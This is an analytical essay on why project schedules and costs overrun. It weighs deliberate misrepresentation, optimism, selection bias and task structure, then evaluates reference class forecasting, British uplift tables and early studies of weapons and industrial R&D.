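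This shows that deception would pay, not that it caused a particular early date. A promoter who lies and a promoter who is sincerely optimistic will both announce a date that is too early, and the finish date can't reveal which of them was sincere. Other evidence could:

- Private forecasts. A liar has a later date in an internal document or would give one in confidence, while an optimist gives the same date everywhere.
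- Reactions to penalties. A liar should become more accurate when a wrong date is costly, while an optimist may not. The students who knew that researchers would check their predictions behaved like optimists, although they risked only embarrassment.
- Direct testimony. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, found intentional deception behind low cost estimates for a small number of urban rail projects. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors said that they had no final proof that lying was the main cause, and proposed questioning many more forecasters.

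NASA provides a partial test of the idea that schedules slip because promoters lie about dates. Its public commitments are later than the dates its project managers work to, whereas a lying promoter would announce a date earlier than the one they privately expected. Three of the four finished projects in GAO's 2026 review still missed the public date by years. Lying alone is a poor explanation for this, though NASA may have chosen both dates with funding in mind.

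Flyvbjerg's position has broadened. In 2018, during the dispute over his data, he and his colleagues named behavioral bias as the root cause of cost overruns and described both deliberate and non-deliberate underestimation. This broader view is easier to defend than the 2002 conclusion.

### Selection

Dates can also be too early when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose that a ministry has nine proposals and that each would really take 60 months. The engineers don't know this, and their estimates are 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 months. The average is 60, so the estimates as a group are unbiased. If the ministry approves the proposals with the shortest estimates, it gets the following results:

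| Proposals approved | Average estimate | Average slip | Average slip factor | Projects late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 months | 20 months | 1.50 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | 45 months | 15 months | 1.34 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 52.5 months | 7.5 months | 1.17 | 4 of 6 |
| All 9 | 60 months | 0 | 1.05 | 4 of 9 |

The ministry has chosen the proposals whose engineers happened to guess too low. The stricter it is, the later its projects are. Nobody will ever discover that the 80-month estimate was too high, because that project never gets built. (The last row has a slip factor above 1.0 for a different reason. Dividing 60 by an estimate that is 20 months too low adds 0.5 to the factor, while an estimate that is 20 months too high takes off only 0.25.)

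Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved the general result in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. They assume that predicted payoffs match true payoffs on average across all proposals. If projects need a predicted payoff above some threshold to be approved, the predictions for approved projects are too high on average, and raising the threshold increases the average error. The result also holds when chance affects the decision, as long as a better prediction makes approval more likely.

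To see how large the effect might be, they used 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest resulting ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran their cost estimates by about 15% on average. With a standard deviation of 50%, the average overrun was around 30%. When they selected only a tenth of a larger pool, using a standard deviation of 40%, the average overrun was almost 40%.

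These results depend on the assumed size of the errors. In the 2002 transport sample, the standard deviation of cost overruns was 39%. Errors of that size would give an overrun of about 20% in the basic Swedish simulation, compared with the 28% that Flyvbjerg measured. The comparison is rough, because real competition could be stricter or looser than choosing 100 projects from 461, but it suggests that selection could account for a large part of the overrun.

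The result also weakens the comparison between road and rail. If rail projects face more competition for approval, either selection or lying could explain their larger overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that some promoters lie, but they argue that a record skewed toward overruns doesn't prove it.

Selection probably matters less for schedules. Governments choose projects mainly by cost and benefit, and picking the lowest cost estimates produces early dates only if those projects' time estimates are also too short. Cost and schedule overruns were only weakly related in Ansar and colleagues' data on dams, so choosing on cost probably caused little of the delay there.

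Selection alone cannot explain every delay, because some late work was not chosen for its predicted date. The Canadian students had to write a thesis whatever date they predicted, and they took 64% longer than their best guesses. NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft was already years into development when the agency set a revised date for it, and the aircraft still missed that date by a year.

Selection should be stronger when people judge proposals by their dates, for example when a customer gives the contract to the firm that promises the earliest delivery. News coverage can also select for early dates. If ten companies make honest forecasts and newspapers repeat the earliest, readers will see a date that is too early even if the forecasts are right on average.

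A correction for selection should depend on how many proposals competed and how uncertain their estimates were. Requiring a more favorable forecast for approval makes the average disappointment larger. Choosing by forecast is still worthwhile, because Eliasson and Fosgerau also show that projects selected this way have higher true payoffs than projects chosen at random.

### Structure of the work

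Suppose a project needs ten parts from ten suppliers, each with a 90% chance of delivering on time. Every supplier can honestly say that a delay is unlikely, but if their delays are independent, the chance that all ten parts arrive on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Parallel tasks, each 90% likely to be on time | Chance that all are on time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
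| 20 | 12% |

The manager would need suppliers that are each about 99% reliable to have a 90% chance of receiving all ten parts on time. Early deliveries don't help, because assembly can't begin until the last part arrives. If each part has a 10% chance of being three months late, the average delay is 0.3 months per part but almost two months for the project.

The 35% is too low if the delays have a common cause. A pandemic or a port strike would delay several suppliers at once, so the delays would overlap more often. In the extreme case where all ten suppliers are late together or not at all, the project has a 90% chance of being on time. Most projects fall between this case and fully independent delays.

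When tasks follow one another, early and late finishes tend to cancel out if each planned duration is the true average and each crew can start as soon as the previous one finishes. Often the next crew can't start early. Suppose that two tasks should take four weeks each, and each is equally likely to finish a week early or a week late. If the second crew isn't available before its booked date, it starts on that date when the first task finishes early, but a week later when the first task finishes late. The project will then be half a week late on average, although both estimates are unbiased.

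People may also use up any time they save. Students told Buehler and colleagues that they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. In the study of weekly tasks, completion dates for schoolwork correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while predicted dates correlated only weakly (0.23). An external deadline can therefore lead people to finish late work sooner, but it gives them little reason to finish early.

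Planners often use the most likely duration of a task instead of its average. Suppose a task takes four weeks in 80% of cases and nine weeks in the rest. The most likely duration is four weeks, but the average is five. A chain of ten such tasks has a planned length of 40 weeks and an average length of 50, which gives a slip factor of 1.25. The chain has an 11% chance of finishing in 40 weeks, yet a reviewer who checked the estimates one at a time would find about four in five correct.

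Rework makes the longest delays longer. If a component takes six months to build and one in four fails inspection, a manufacturer who starts again after each failure needs eight months on average to make one that passes. About one component in 16 fails twice and takes at least 18 months. The delay is worse when inspectors find a fault after other work has covered it, as with ITER's first module.

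All these mechanisms make lateness more common than early completion. A four-week task can finish at most four weeks early, and in practice perhaps one, but it can finish a year late. This imbalance should affect large projects more because they have more parts that must arrive together and longer chains of dependent work, which fits the contrast between nuclear plants and solar farms.

The arithmetic explains why a plan made by adding up likely durations will be too short, but not why experienced planners keep making such plans. Someone who had seen twenty late projects could add a reserve without knowing anything about probability. People underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely problems will occur, and Kahneman and Tversky counted this mistake as part of the planning fallacy. In their example, a building is on time only if there are no strikes, late materials or bad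 weather. A promoter who understands the arithmetic may also prefer the shorter plan. Schedules therefore slip more often because of the arithmetic combined with optimism or lying than because of the arithmetic alone.

### Leaders with and without something to gain

Suppose the head of a company announces that a new machine will work in three years, and an early date helps the company raise money. Strategic misrepresentation is one reason to distrust this date, because the leader may privately expect five years. A later date in the company's contracts or internal plans would be good evidence of this. Without such evidence, the leader's interest in an early date is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show whether the leader is lying or hopeful. An incentive can also make a sincere forecast worse, because people who would benefit from an early result may find it easier to believe in one.

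A leader who gains nothing from an early date is unlikely to understate the time needed on purpose, but the planning fallacy still applies to anyone who forecasts from a plan for their own project. The thesis students had little to gain from a wrong date, yet fewer than a third finished by the date they thought most likely. A leader who sets a date by adding up the times that ten teams consider likely will also probably set it too early, however honest the teams are.

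Selection bias depends on how the date reached the public, not on the leader's motives. A forecast that became famous because it was the earliest of many needs a larger correction than one a researcher obtained by choosing a leader in advance and asking. Investors or directors may also have chosen a leader because that candidate had the shortest timetable. In that case, even a sincere leader with nothing further to gain is likely to be too optimistic.

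Nobody has measured how much an incentive adds to a schedule slip after allowing for the other causes. The closest figure is the gap between rail and road in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's schedule data, which is 28 percentage points but also reflects differences in technology and competition. A disinterested leader's date needs correcting too, not just an interested one's. Someone who knows the field, gains nothing from the date and isn't doing the work may be a better source than either leader, though such a person can also be too pessimistic, as the observers in the Canadian study were.

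## Tests of reference class forecasting

A forecaster can correct an early date without knowing whether optimism, deception, selection or the structure of the work produced it. Reference class forecasting starts from how late similar projects were instead of from the new project's own plan. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects whose records start from the same stage of approval as the new plan.
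2. Work out each project's slip factor and list the factors from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what risk of finishing late is acceptable.
4. Find the slip factor that only that share of past projects exceeded, and multiply the planned duration by it.

The uplift is the percentage that the last step adds to the plan.

### A worked example

Suppose that engineers expect a new project to take 40 months from approval to opening, and that the planner has records of ten similar projects, invented for the purpose:

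| Project | Planned months | Actual months | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 1.05 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 1.10 |
| E | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| F | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| G | 30 | 42 | 1.40 |
| H | 24 | 36 | 1.50 |
| I | 36 | 72 | 2.00 |
| J | 20 | 60 | 3.00 |

Five of the ten projects had factors above 1.20, so for a 50% risk of lateness the uplift is 20% and the forecast is 48 months. Two had factors above 1.50, so for a 20% risk the uplift is 50% and the forecast is 60 months.

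The planner expects to miss the 60-month forecast less often than the 48-month one, but that doesn't make it a better guess. Someone deciding how long to rent a temporary building would probably prefer the later date, because running out of space is worse than paying a few months of unnecessary rent.

The real risks are somewhat higher than 50% and 20%, because ten projects are a small sample. If the new project is like the others, it is equally likely to fall into any of 11 positions: before A, between any two neighbors, or after J. Three of those positions come after H, so the chance of taking longer than 60 months is 3/11, or 27%. With 20 past projects, the same calculation gives 24%, and with 100 it gives 21%.

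The choice of projects can matter more than their number. Suppose a cautious reviewer drops A, B and C because they were simpler than the new project. To keep the risk at 20% or less, the forecast must cover six of the remaining seven projects, which requires a factor of 2.00 and gives 80 months. A promoter who drops I and J as freak cases needs a factor of only 1.40 and gets 56 months. The two forecasts differ by two years, although neither person changed any of the records.

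### British guidance

Britain was the first country to make reference class forecasting compulsory. In 2003 the government required it for Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles on the method, reports that Denmark soon followed Britain, and that governments in Australia, Norway, South Africa and several other countries have used it on individual projects.

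The British transport guidance of 2004 gave planners percentages to add to cost estimates, but none for correcting opening dates. For a 50% risk of exceeding the budget, planners were to add 40% to the estimate for a rail project and 15% for a road. For a 20% risk, they were to add 57% for rail and 32% for a road.

Oxford Global Projects, Budzier's consultancy, extended the uplifts to schedules in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). It gave uplifts for three successive stages of approval: the strategic outline business case, the outline business case, and the full business case, at which the government decides to build.

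| Project type | Projects | Share late | Mean overrun, full case | Uplift for 50% risk, all stages | Uplift for 20% risk, full case | Uplift for 20% risk, outline case | Uplift for 20% risk, strategic outline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 28% | 20% | 61% | 78% | 73% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% | 69% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 17% | 4% | 40% | 57% | 52% |
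| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 32% | 5% | 68% | 85% | 80% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 28% | 0% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Trains and carriages | 20 | 2 in 10 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 12% |

For a railway planned to take six years at the full business case, the forecast would be 7.2 years if planners accept a 50% risk of finishing later than forecast, and 9.7 years if they accept a 20% risk. For buildings, the uplift (the percentage added to the planned duration) rises from 5% at the 50% risk level to 68% at the 20% level, so most of the correction protects against a minority of very late projects.

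The early-stage figures look doubtful. The uplifts for a 20% risk should be largest at the strategic outline stage, when planners know least, but for most project types they are smaller than at the outline stage. The increases are also suspiciously uniform. Compared with the full case, the uplift is 12 percentage points higher at the strategic outline stage for all six types, and 17 points higher at the outline stage for every type except IT. Trains and office buildings are unlikely to have such similar histories, so the team probably applied a common adjustment instead of measuring each type separately.

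In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, the government's peer reviewers, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), also reported pairs of values in the accompanying spreadsheet that matched to 13 decimal places, and formulas in cells where they expected data. They were unsure whether this was intentional. The full-case figures are the ones to rely on, which is a problem when judging a date that a promoter announced before the full case.

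De Reyck and colleagues agreed that the method suits early forecasts but wanted better evidence that these particular uplifts work. They recommended building the distributions from some of the projects and testing them on the rest. The Oxford team had called a class of 20 to 30 similar projects "robust to derive meaningful insights". The method had been compulsory for 17 years, and the reviewers thought the Oxford team's claim needed support from a comparison of forecasts made since 2004 with the eventual results.

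The reviewers also objected that the team's means leave out the highest and lowest 5% of projects. Extreme delays are part of the risk, so leaving them out makes projects look safer than they are. The reviewers wanted governments to set budgets by the mean instead of the median. That suits a treasury with many projects, but not a city waiting for one tram.

### Choosing the class

For some projects, the choice between a national and an international reference class changes the forecast more than any other decision. The Department for Transport's update lists 36 British IT projects with schedule data. Their median overrun was 51%, and a fifth of them overran by more than 140%. For IT projects worldwide, the median overrun was 0%, and a fifth overran by more than 58%. If a British IT project is planned to take 24 months and the accepted risk of exceeding the forecast is 20%, the British class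 gives a forecast of 58 months and the international class gives 38.

Under the update's rule, forecasts use international data when there are fewer than 20 British projects, so a British IT project should get the longer forecast. But the Oxford team tested for differences between British and other projects only in transport, and De Reyck and colleagues suggested extending the test to IT.

The eight British rail projects with schedule data did better than foreign ones. Keeping the risk of a late finish to 20% meant adding 17% to the planned schedule, rather than 61%. The team found no statistically significant difference and recommended using the international reference class, but a test with only eight British projects can easily miss a large difference. The international class might therefore be too pessimistic for British projects, though eight projects are too few to rely on instead.

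Larger classes usually reach further into the past. The rail records run from 1964 to 2011, those for bridges and tunnels start in 1931, and those for buildings start in 1851. Builders in 1851 worked with different tools and under different laws, so their delays may be a poor guide to how late a concert hall will run today. Old data may still be useful for dams, whose schedule estimates did not improve over seven decades. But Chapman showed that costs on English roads did improve, and a class made up mostly of older roads would not have reflected the change. A forecaster should therefore check for a trend before pooling the decades, and the peer reviewers asked the Oxford team whether it had found one.

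The same group of researchers can also produce different reference classes. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's Muskrat Falls report, railways overran their schedules by 48% on average and 80% were late. In the 2020 update, the mean overrun was 28% and about 60% were late. Leaving out the extremes explains some of the gap between the means but none of the gap between the shares of late projects. Both reports drew on the Oxford database, so the difference must come largely from which projects the researchers included or how they measured them.

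Some projects have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, and Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to forecast one from projects of similar novelty and complexity. They also discuss an argument by Graham Winch, a British project researcher, that a project's uniqueness may matter as much as its industry. Both ideas are sensible, but a promoter and a critic will disagree more readily about how novel, complex or unique a project is than about whether it is a railway.

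A more basic objection is that past records can describe only known risks, while large projects run into surprises nobody could have listed. Logically, this seems to me only half right, because past projects met surprises too, and their slip factors include the resulting delays.

A forecaster can expect about the usual amount of trouble without knowing that a port will close or a weld will crack. The objection is stronger when a new project could fail in a way that no earlier project in its class has.

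### Accuracy tests

Researchers usually test the method on finished projects by comparing the forecasts it would have produced with the actual results. Most of these tests concern cost, but a few include time.

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, studied how similar the projects in a class need to be. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties, such as industry, size or country, best identify similar projects. They then used between one and six of the highest-ranked properties to build classes from 52 real projects, and measured how much the resulting uplifts improved the original forecasts.

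| Properties used | Improvement in time forecasts | Improvement in cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 3.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |

Closer matches improved time forecasts more than cost forecasts. The improvements are in percentage points, and the researchers call these results preliminary. But the classes must have become tiny, because even if each property had only two possible values, five properties would create 32 classes, with fewer than two projects per class on average. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the later journal version found the same trade-off, in which narrower classes are more accurate but less reliable.

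Servranckx and colleagues also tried uplifts that accounted for the spread of past errors. These made time forecasts an average of 6.4 points worse than the originals, apparently because they overcorrected. An uplift that guards against a bad outcome will often be too large for the typical project, so closeness to the actual date is a poor way to judge a cautious forecast.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) is the best-known comparison of reference class forecasting with other methods. It covers Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random duration for each task and adds up the results. It also covers earned value management, which projects the finish from the progress so far, assuming that the remaining work goes either as planned or at the current pace. The researchers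 tried four reference classes, from a broad sector down to very similar projects, and measured the average percentage error of each forecast. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both time and cost.

It is unclear how reliable this result is. The Department for Transport's update describes a test on 56 construction projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues describe data from a single project. Both could be right if the researchers drew the reference classes from the 56 projects and forecast only one of them, but then the method might have won by luck. In both accounts, the method beat its rivals only when the reference class closely resembled the project.

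Batselier and Vanhoucke also reported that the method gave the most stable forecasts. Stability is a weak advantage, because a forecast that nobody revises is stable even when it is wrong. Once a project is under way, its progress is also evidence. In a follow-up on 23 construction projects, the same researchers used similar past projects to decide how heavily to weight recent progress. This reduced errors by 13.9% in time forecasts and 22.2% in cost forecasts, compared with the best earned value method.

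The cost tests suggest that reference class forecasting is most useful before a project is designed and where existing forecasts are inaccurate. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, whose work the Department for Transport's update summarizes, built their distributions from three quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and tested the forecasts on the rest. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before design, but simple regression did better once the design was finished. In Iceland, a study of 110 transport projects found no pressing reason to adopt the method, because the road agency's forecasts were already fairly accurate.

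Some of the evidence for reference class forecasting is weaker than it sounds. Two studies of the London Array, an offshore wind farm, used nine and ten earlier British wind farms as the reference class. The second recommended extending the schedule by 30% to get a 60% chance of finishing on time. The Department for Transport's update cites these studies as showing that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time, but any later deadline is easier to meet. A better test would check whether about 60% of such projects would have finished within the 30% extension.

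### Results in practice

Tests on old projects avoid the political pressures on live ones. Park instead examined 39 large British transport projects approved by the government after 2003, when the method became compulsory, and finished before 2019. Their costs overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 British public projects.

The drop from 38% to 5% exaggerates what the method achieved. The 50 earlier projects covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. Some of the drop may also come from wider changes that England's highways agency made around 2007. And because Park measured overruns against budgets that included contingency, a larger uplift makes the budget more realistic and reduces the overrun even if the road costs as much as before. A £115 million road is 15% over a £100 million budget,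 but on budget once planners add a 15% uplift.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended share within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Mean cost overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median cost overrun | −4.8% | 0% |

The difference between 62% and 53% could easily be chance in samples this small. Comparing each figure with the share of projects the budgets were meant to cover is more informative. The American budgets were meant to be enough for 70% of projects but were enough for only 53%, so the simulations had understated the risk. The British budgets were enough for at least the intended share.

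None of this shows that reference class forecasting corrects dates. Park measured only costs and notes that the transport ministry applied the method only to costs, although the Treasury's rule also covered duration.

### The Edinburgh tram

In 2004 consultants used the new rail uplifts to check the estimated cost of a tram line in Edinburgh. The tram opened in 2014, three years late. The guidance of the time had no schedule uplifts, so the delay isn't evidence against reference class forecasting, though people sometimes treat the tram as a failure of the method.

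The city council approved the tram's final business case in late 2007 for an opening in 2011, less than four years later. Adding the 61% uplift for rail from the 2020 figures would have moved the forecast to 2013, which is closer but still about a year before passengers could board. Such a forecast is expected to be too early for one project in five, and the tram was one of them.

One tram project therefore can't show whether the uplift was right. If no project ever finished after a date set to carry a 20% risk of delay, the uplift would be too large. A proper check would collect many such forecasts and count how often the projects finished later than predicted.

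### When the uplift becomes the plan

Builders who know about an uplift may use it up. A contractor with 60 months instead of 40 has less reason to hurry, and officials who see money left in the budget may ask for a larger station. The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments often finished on the day of the deadline, so a later deadline could well lead to a later finish.

Flyvbjerg and other defenders reply that managers shouldn't have easy access to the contingency. For schedules, this means giving the builders the earlier date and the public the later one, much as NASA keeps a reserve at headquarters. The weakness of this arrangement is that the builders can read the public date too.

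Promoters can also shorten their estimates in advance to offset the uplift. A promoter who wants to announce 48 months and knows that officials will add 50% can submit a plan of 32 months. The project will then enter the records with a very high slip factor, which raises the uplift for the next project and gives its promoter a reason to submit an even shorter plan.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg have disagreed about how well the method handles deliberate bias. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political motives were the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce deliberate bias too, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because the forecast comes from past results instead of the promoter's judgment. Kahneman's condition is demanding because an independent agency can choose the reference class, but its forecast is still a multiple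 of the duration in the promoter's plan. To stop the promoter from shortening that plan, the agency would have to estimate the duration itself or penalize plans that turn out to be far too short.

Large uplifts are also hard to accept. Cantarelli and colleagues cite data showing that a rail project needs a 68% cost uplift to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%, which would raise a $1 billion budget to $1.68 billion. They suspect that politicians would settle for 20% or 30%, which might be too little to cover the likely overrun but enough to encourage waste. Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest reducing the risk of extreme overruns instead of budgeting for them in advance. That is reasonable, but Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how much a given precaution should lower the uplift.

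A study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed found that reference class forecasts would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. The method did not improve the economic performance of the whole group. A realistic date could likewise stop a useful project if it makes supporters lose patience.

Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that substantial evidence supports the method's accuracy on cost, and that most recent criticism concerns how people use it rather than its core logic. Their view deserves some weight because the reviewers include both Cantarelli, who has published with Flyvbjerg, and Jeffrey Pinto, who has criticized the method. But choosing the reference class is part of the method itself, and different reasonable choices can move a date by years. The reviewers call for research that follows projects after planners have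 added an uplift, to see whether the extra allowance covers real problems or creates new delays and costs.

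## Studies of time estimates in research and development projects

Forecasters have few records to use as a reference class for a research project. Analysts have compared planned and actual durations for hundreds of dams and railways and more than a thousand IT projects. But most of the equivalent studies of research and development (R&D) are over fifty years old, and several measured cost instead of time. Clinical trials are the main modern exception, because the public bodies that fund them record what each research team promised.

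### Weapon systems of the 1950s

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, produced some of the first systematic figures on schedule slips. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared early estimates of when a weapon system would become operational with the actual date. They had usable dates for ten systems. Dividing each system's slip by its slip factor (actual duration divided by planned duration) minus one gives the approximate length of the original plan.

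| System | Slip | Slip factor | Approximate planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 2.5 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 1.6 | 5 years |
| 3 | 3.0 years | 1.5 | 6 years |
| 4 | 3.0 years | 1.5 | 6 years |
| 5 | 2.0 years | 2.0 | 2 years |
| 6 | 2.0 years | 1.5 | 4 years |
| 7 | 1.3 years | 1.3 | 4.3 years |
| 8 | 0.7 years | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
| 9 | 0.5 years | 1.2 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 0.3 years | 1.1 | 3 years |

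All ten systems were late, by 2.0 years on average, with a mean slip factor of 1.5. The medians are the same, so these averages don't depend on one extreme case. Marshall and Meckling add that other studies of many more systems tended to confirm the result.

Where several early estimates existed, or where it was unclear when a system had become operational, Marshall and Meckling chose the dates that gave the smallest reasonable error, so the true delays were probably somewhat longer. Lack of money doesn't explain the delays, because the government had not held development spending below the originally planned level in any of the ten cases.

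All ten systems became operational, so the sample contains no abandoned programs. It also contains no basic research. Marshall and Meckling studied what they called operational development, or building useful equipment from ideas that engineers have already tested. Their definition includes developing a jet aircraft but not developing the first jet engine.

Their mean of 1.5 is only a little above the factors of 1.3 and 1.4 that GAO reported for American weapons in 2020 and 2024. Six decades of new management methods seem to have made at most a modest difference, although the samples are too different for a precise comparison.

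The other major study of the period, *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962), came from Harvard Business School and contains detailed histories of twelve weapon programs and seven commercial products. Peck and Scherer observed that programs with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson quotes this observation and cites an estimated correlation of 0.57 between delay and cost overrun in weapon programs. Ansar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 for dams, but they calculated it differently.

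### Was time easier to estimate than cost?

Marshall and Meckling had cost data for 22 systems, including the ten with dates. For each system, they divided the latest estimate of unit production cost by the earliest. Two analysts then separately adjusted the ratios for inflation and for changes in the number of units ordered, since each unit costs more in a smaller order. Technical experts graded the advance each program had attempted as small, medium or large.

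| Group | Systems | Mean factor, first analyst | Mean factor, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, small advance | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Cost, medium advance | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cost, large advance | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Cost, all systems | 22 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Time, all systems with dates | 10 | 1.5 | Not applicable |

A mean factor of 1.5 for time, against 2.4 or 3.2 for cost, makes the planners look much better at predicting dates than costs. Marshall and Meckling exaggerate the contrast further by writing that the latest cost estimates exceeded the earliest by 240 to 300%. A factor of 2.4 is an increase of 140%, and a factor of 3.2 is an increase of 220%.

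The difference between the average cost and time factors comes entirely from the programs that attempted large advances. For small and medium advances, the cost factors of 1.3 to 1.8 are about the same as the overall time factor. The cost figures also include programs that the military had cancelled or not yet finished, while the time figures include only those that reached operation. If the cancelled programs had been running very late, they raised the cost average without affecting the time average.

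Managers can also spend money to protect a date. Marshall and Meckling point out that cost, time and performance can be traded for one another to some extent, because a program can usually deliver the same performance earlier if it spends more. In the 1950s the armed forces penalized contractors more heavily for poor performance than for lateness or overspending, so contractors who ran into technical trouble overspent or delivered late rather than let performance suffer. A contractor who doubled the engineering staff to stay on schedule would have had a high cost factor and a low time factor, even if the original plan had badly misjudged the work.

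Very high time factors are also hard to observe. A project planned for four years would take 20 at a factor of 5, and few customers would wait that long for a weapon designed against a current enemy. A program that costs five times its estimate, however, may well survive if the customer still wants the product.

For these reasons, the RAND data show that finished programs missed their dates by a smaller ratio than their costs, but not that planners understood the time required any better. The difference also shrank later. *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness*, a RAND report on the 1970s by Dews, Smith and colleagues, put cost growth in weapon programs at about 20% and schedule slippage at just over 10%. Some of this apparent improvement over earlier programs may come from measuring against later estimates, which Marshall and Meckling had found to be more accurate. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's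 IT data, schedules overran by more than costs, so time is not always easier to predict than cost.

The same trade-offs complicate any announced date. Marshall and Meckling thought it nearly meaningless to call a weapon "technically feasible" without giving a cost and a date, because almost anything physically possible is feasible eventually. Likewise, a developer who names a year but no level of performance can always meet the date by delivering something weaker. Most of the 22 systems fell short of their promised performance in some respect, often reliability, but usually by much less than they missed their cost estimates and planned dates.

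### Industrial laboratories

Cost-plus contracts gave military contractors of the period an unusual reason to promise too much. The government paid whatever the work cost, so a low estimate helped a firm win the contract and did it little harm afterwards. A company that funds its own research pays for its own mistakes, so one might expect it to forecast better.

The early evidence gave little support to this hope. *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects* (Thomas, 1971) found little of it, and what there was suggested that cost estimates were extremely inaccurate. One of the more detailed studies, *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968), covers 144 completed projects in five corporate laboratories, three belonging to chemical companies, one to an instrument maker and one to an equipment manufacturer.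 The estimates came from the forms managers filled in when they approved each project, and the actual costs came from the accounts.

Meadows and Marquis measured only cost overruns, but their study is still useful for schedules because it includes failed projects, which the RAND time data leave out. They classed a project as a technical failure if the laboratory closed it because of unforeseen technical difficulties, and as a commercial failure if it led to a product that nobody bought. In the three laboratories with the necessary data, unsuccessful projects as a group overran by more than successful ones, so an average for successful projects alone would have been too low.

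At one of the chemical laboratories, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates, while a quarter cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. At the laboratory with the best forecasts, the initial estimates explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs, even after Meadows and Marquis corrected them with the best formula they could fit to those same projects. An uplift, which multiplies every estimate by the same factor, removes the average error, but a manager still can't tell which projects will run far over.

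The laboratories were no better at predicting technical success than at predicting time. Staff at two of them estimated each project's chance of technical success before approving it, but the estimates hardly separated the projects that worked from those that didn't. The companies typically spent more than half of their development budgets on projects that failed technically or commercially. For those projects, even an accurate finish date would have been little use to someone waiting for the product.

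Meadows and Marquis also doubted that comparing the first forecast with the final result fully describes the error. When managers notice that a project is behind, they revise the forecast and change the staffing or the budget, so the forecast and the outcome affect each other. They wrote that most research managers had seen a project whose expected and actual costs kept overtaking each other while the technical solution always seemed close. In such a case, the first estimate may have been sensible for the project that management originally approved.

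Better planning may help somewhat. Meadows and Marquis cite a study by Rubin of 37 government-sponsored development projects, which measured both cost and schedule overruns. Twenty used PERT, a method that maps how tasks depend on one another. About 40% of the PERT group overran, compared with 71% of the others. With so few projects, chance could explain much of the difference, and laboratories that chose PERT may already have been better managed. One of the chemical laboratories also forecast its costs more accurately after it moved decisions from a central committee to teams that included production and marketing staff.

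### How much novelty adds

Cost overruns clearly grew with the size of the technical advance. In the RAND data, programs that attempted a large advance had a mean cost factor 2.4 to 3.8 times that of programs that attempted a small one, depending on which analyst made the adjustments. *Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) gives mean factors of 4.2 for large advances and 1.3 for small ones. These appear to be averages of the two analysts' figures from the same RAND data, so they don't add independent support.

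The gradient was less steep in industry. At one chemical laboratory, projects that customers suggested cost 1.27 times their estimates on average, compared with 2.02 times for projects from the marketing department and 2.20 times for those from the laboratory's own scientists. Meadows and Marquis think this reflects novelty, because customers tend to ask for changes to an existing product while scientists propose harder problems. That is plausible, but customers' projects were also much more likely to succeed commercially, and successful projects had smaller overruns whatever their origin. Another explanation may be that customers who ask for a product know what they want.

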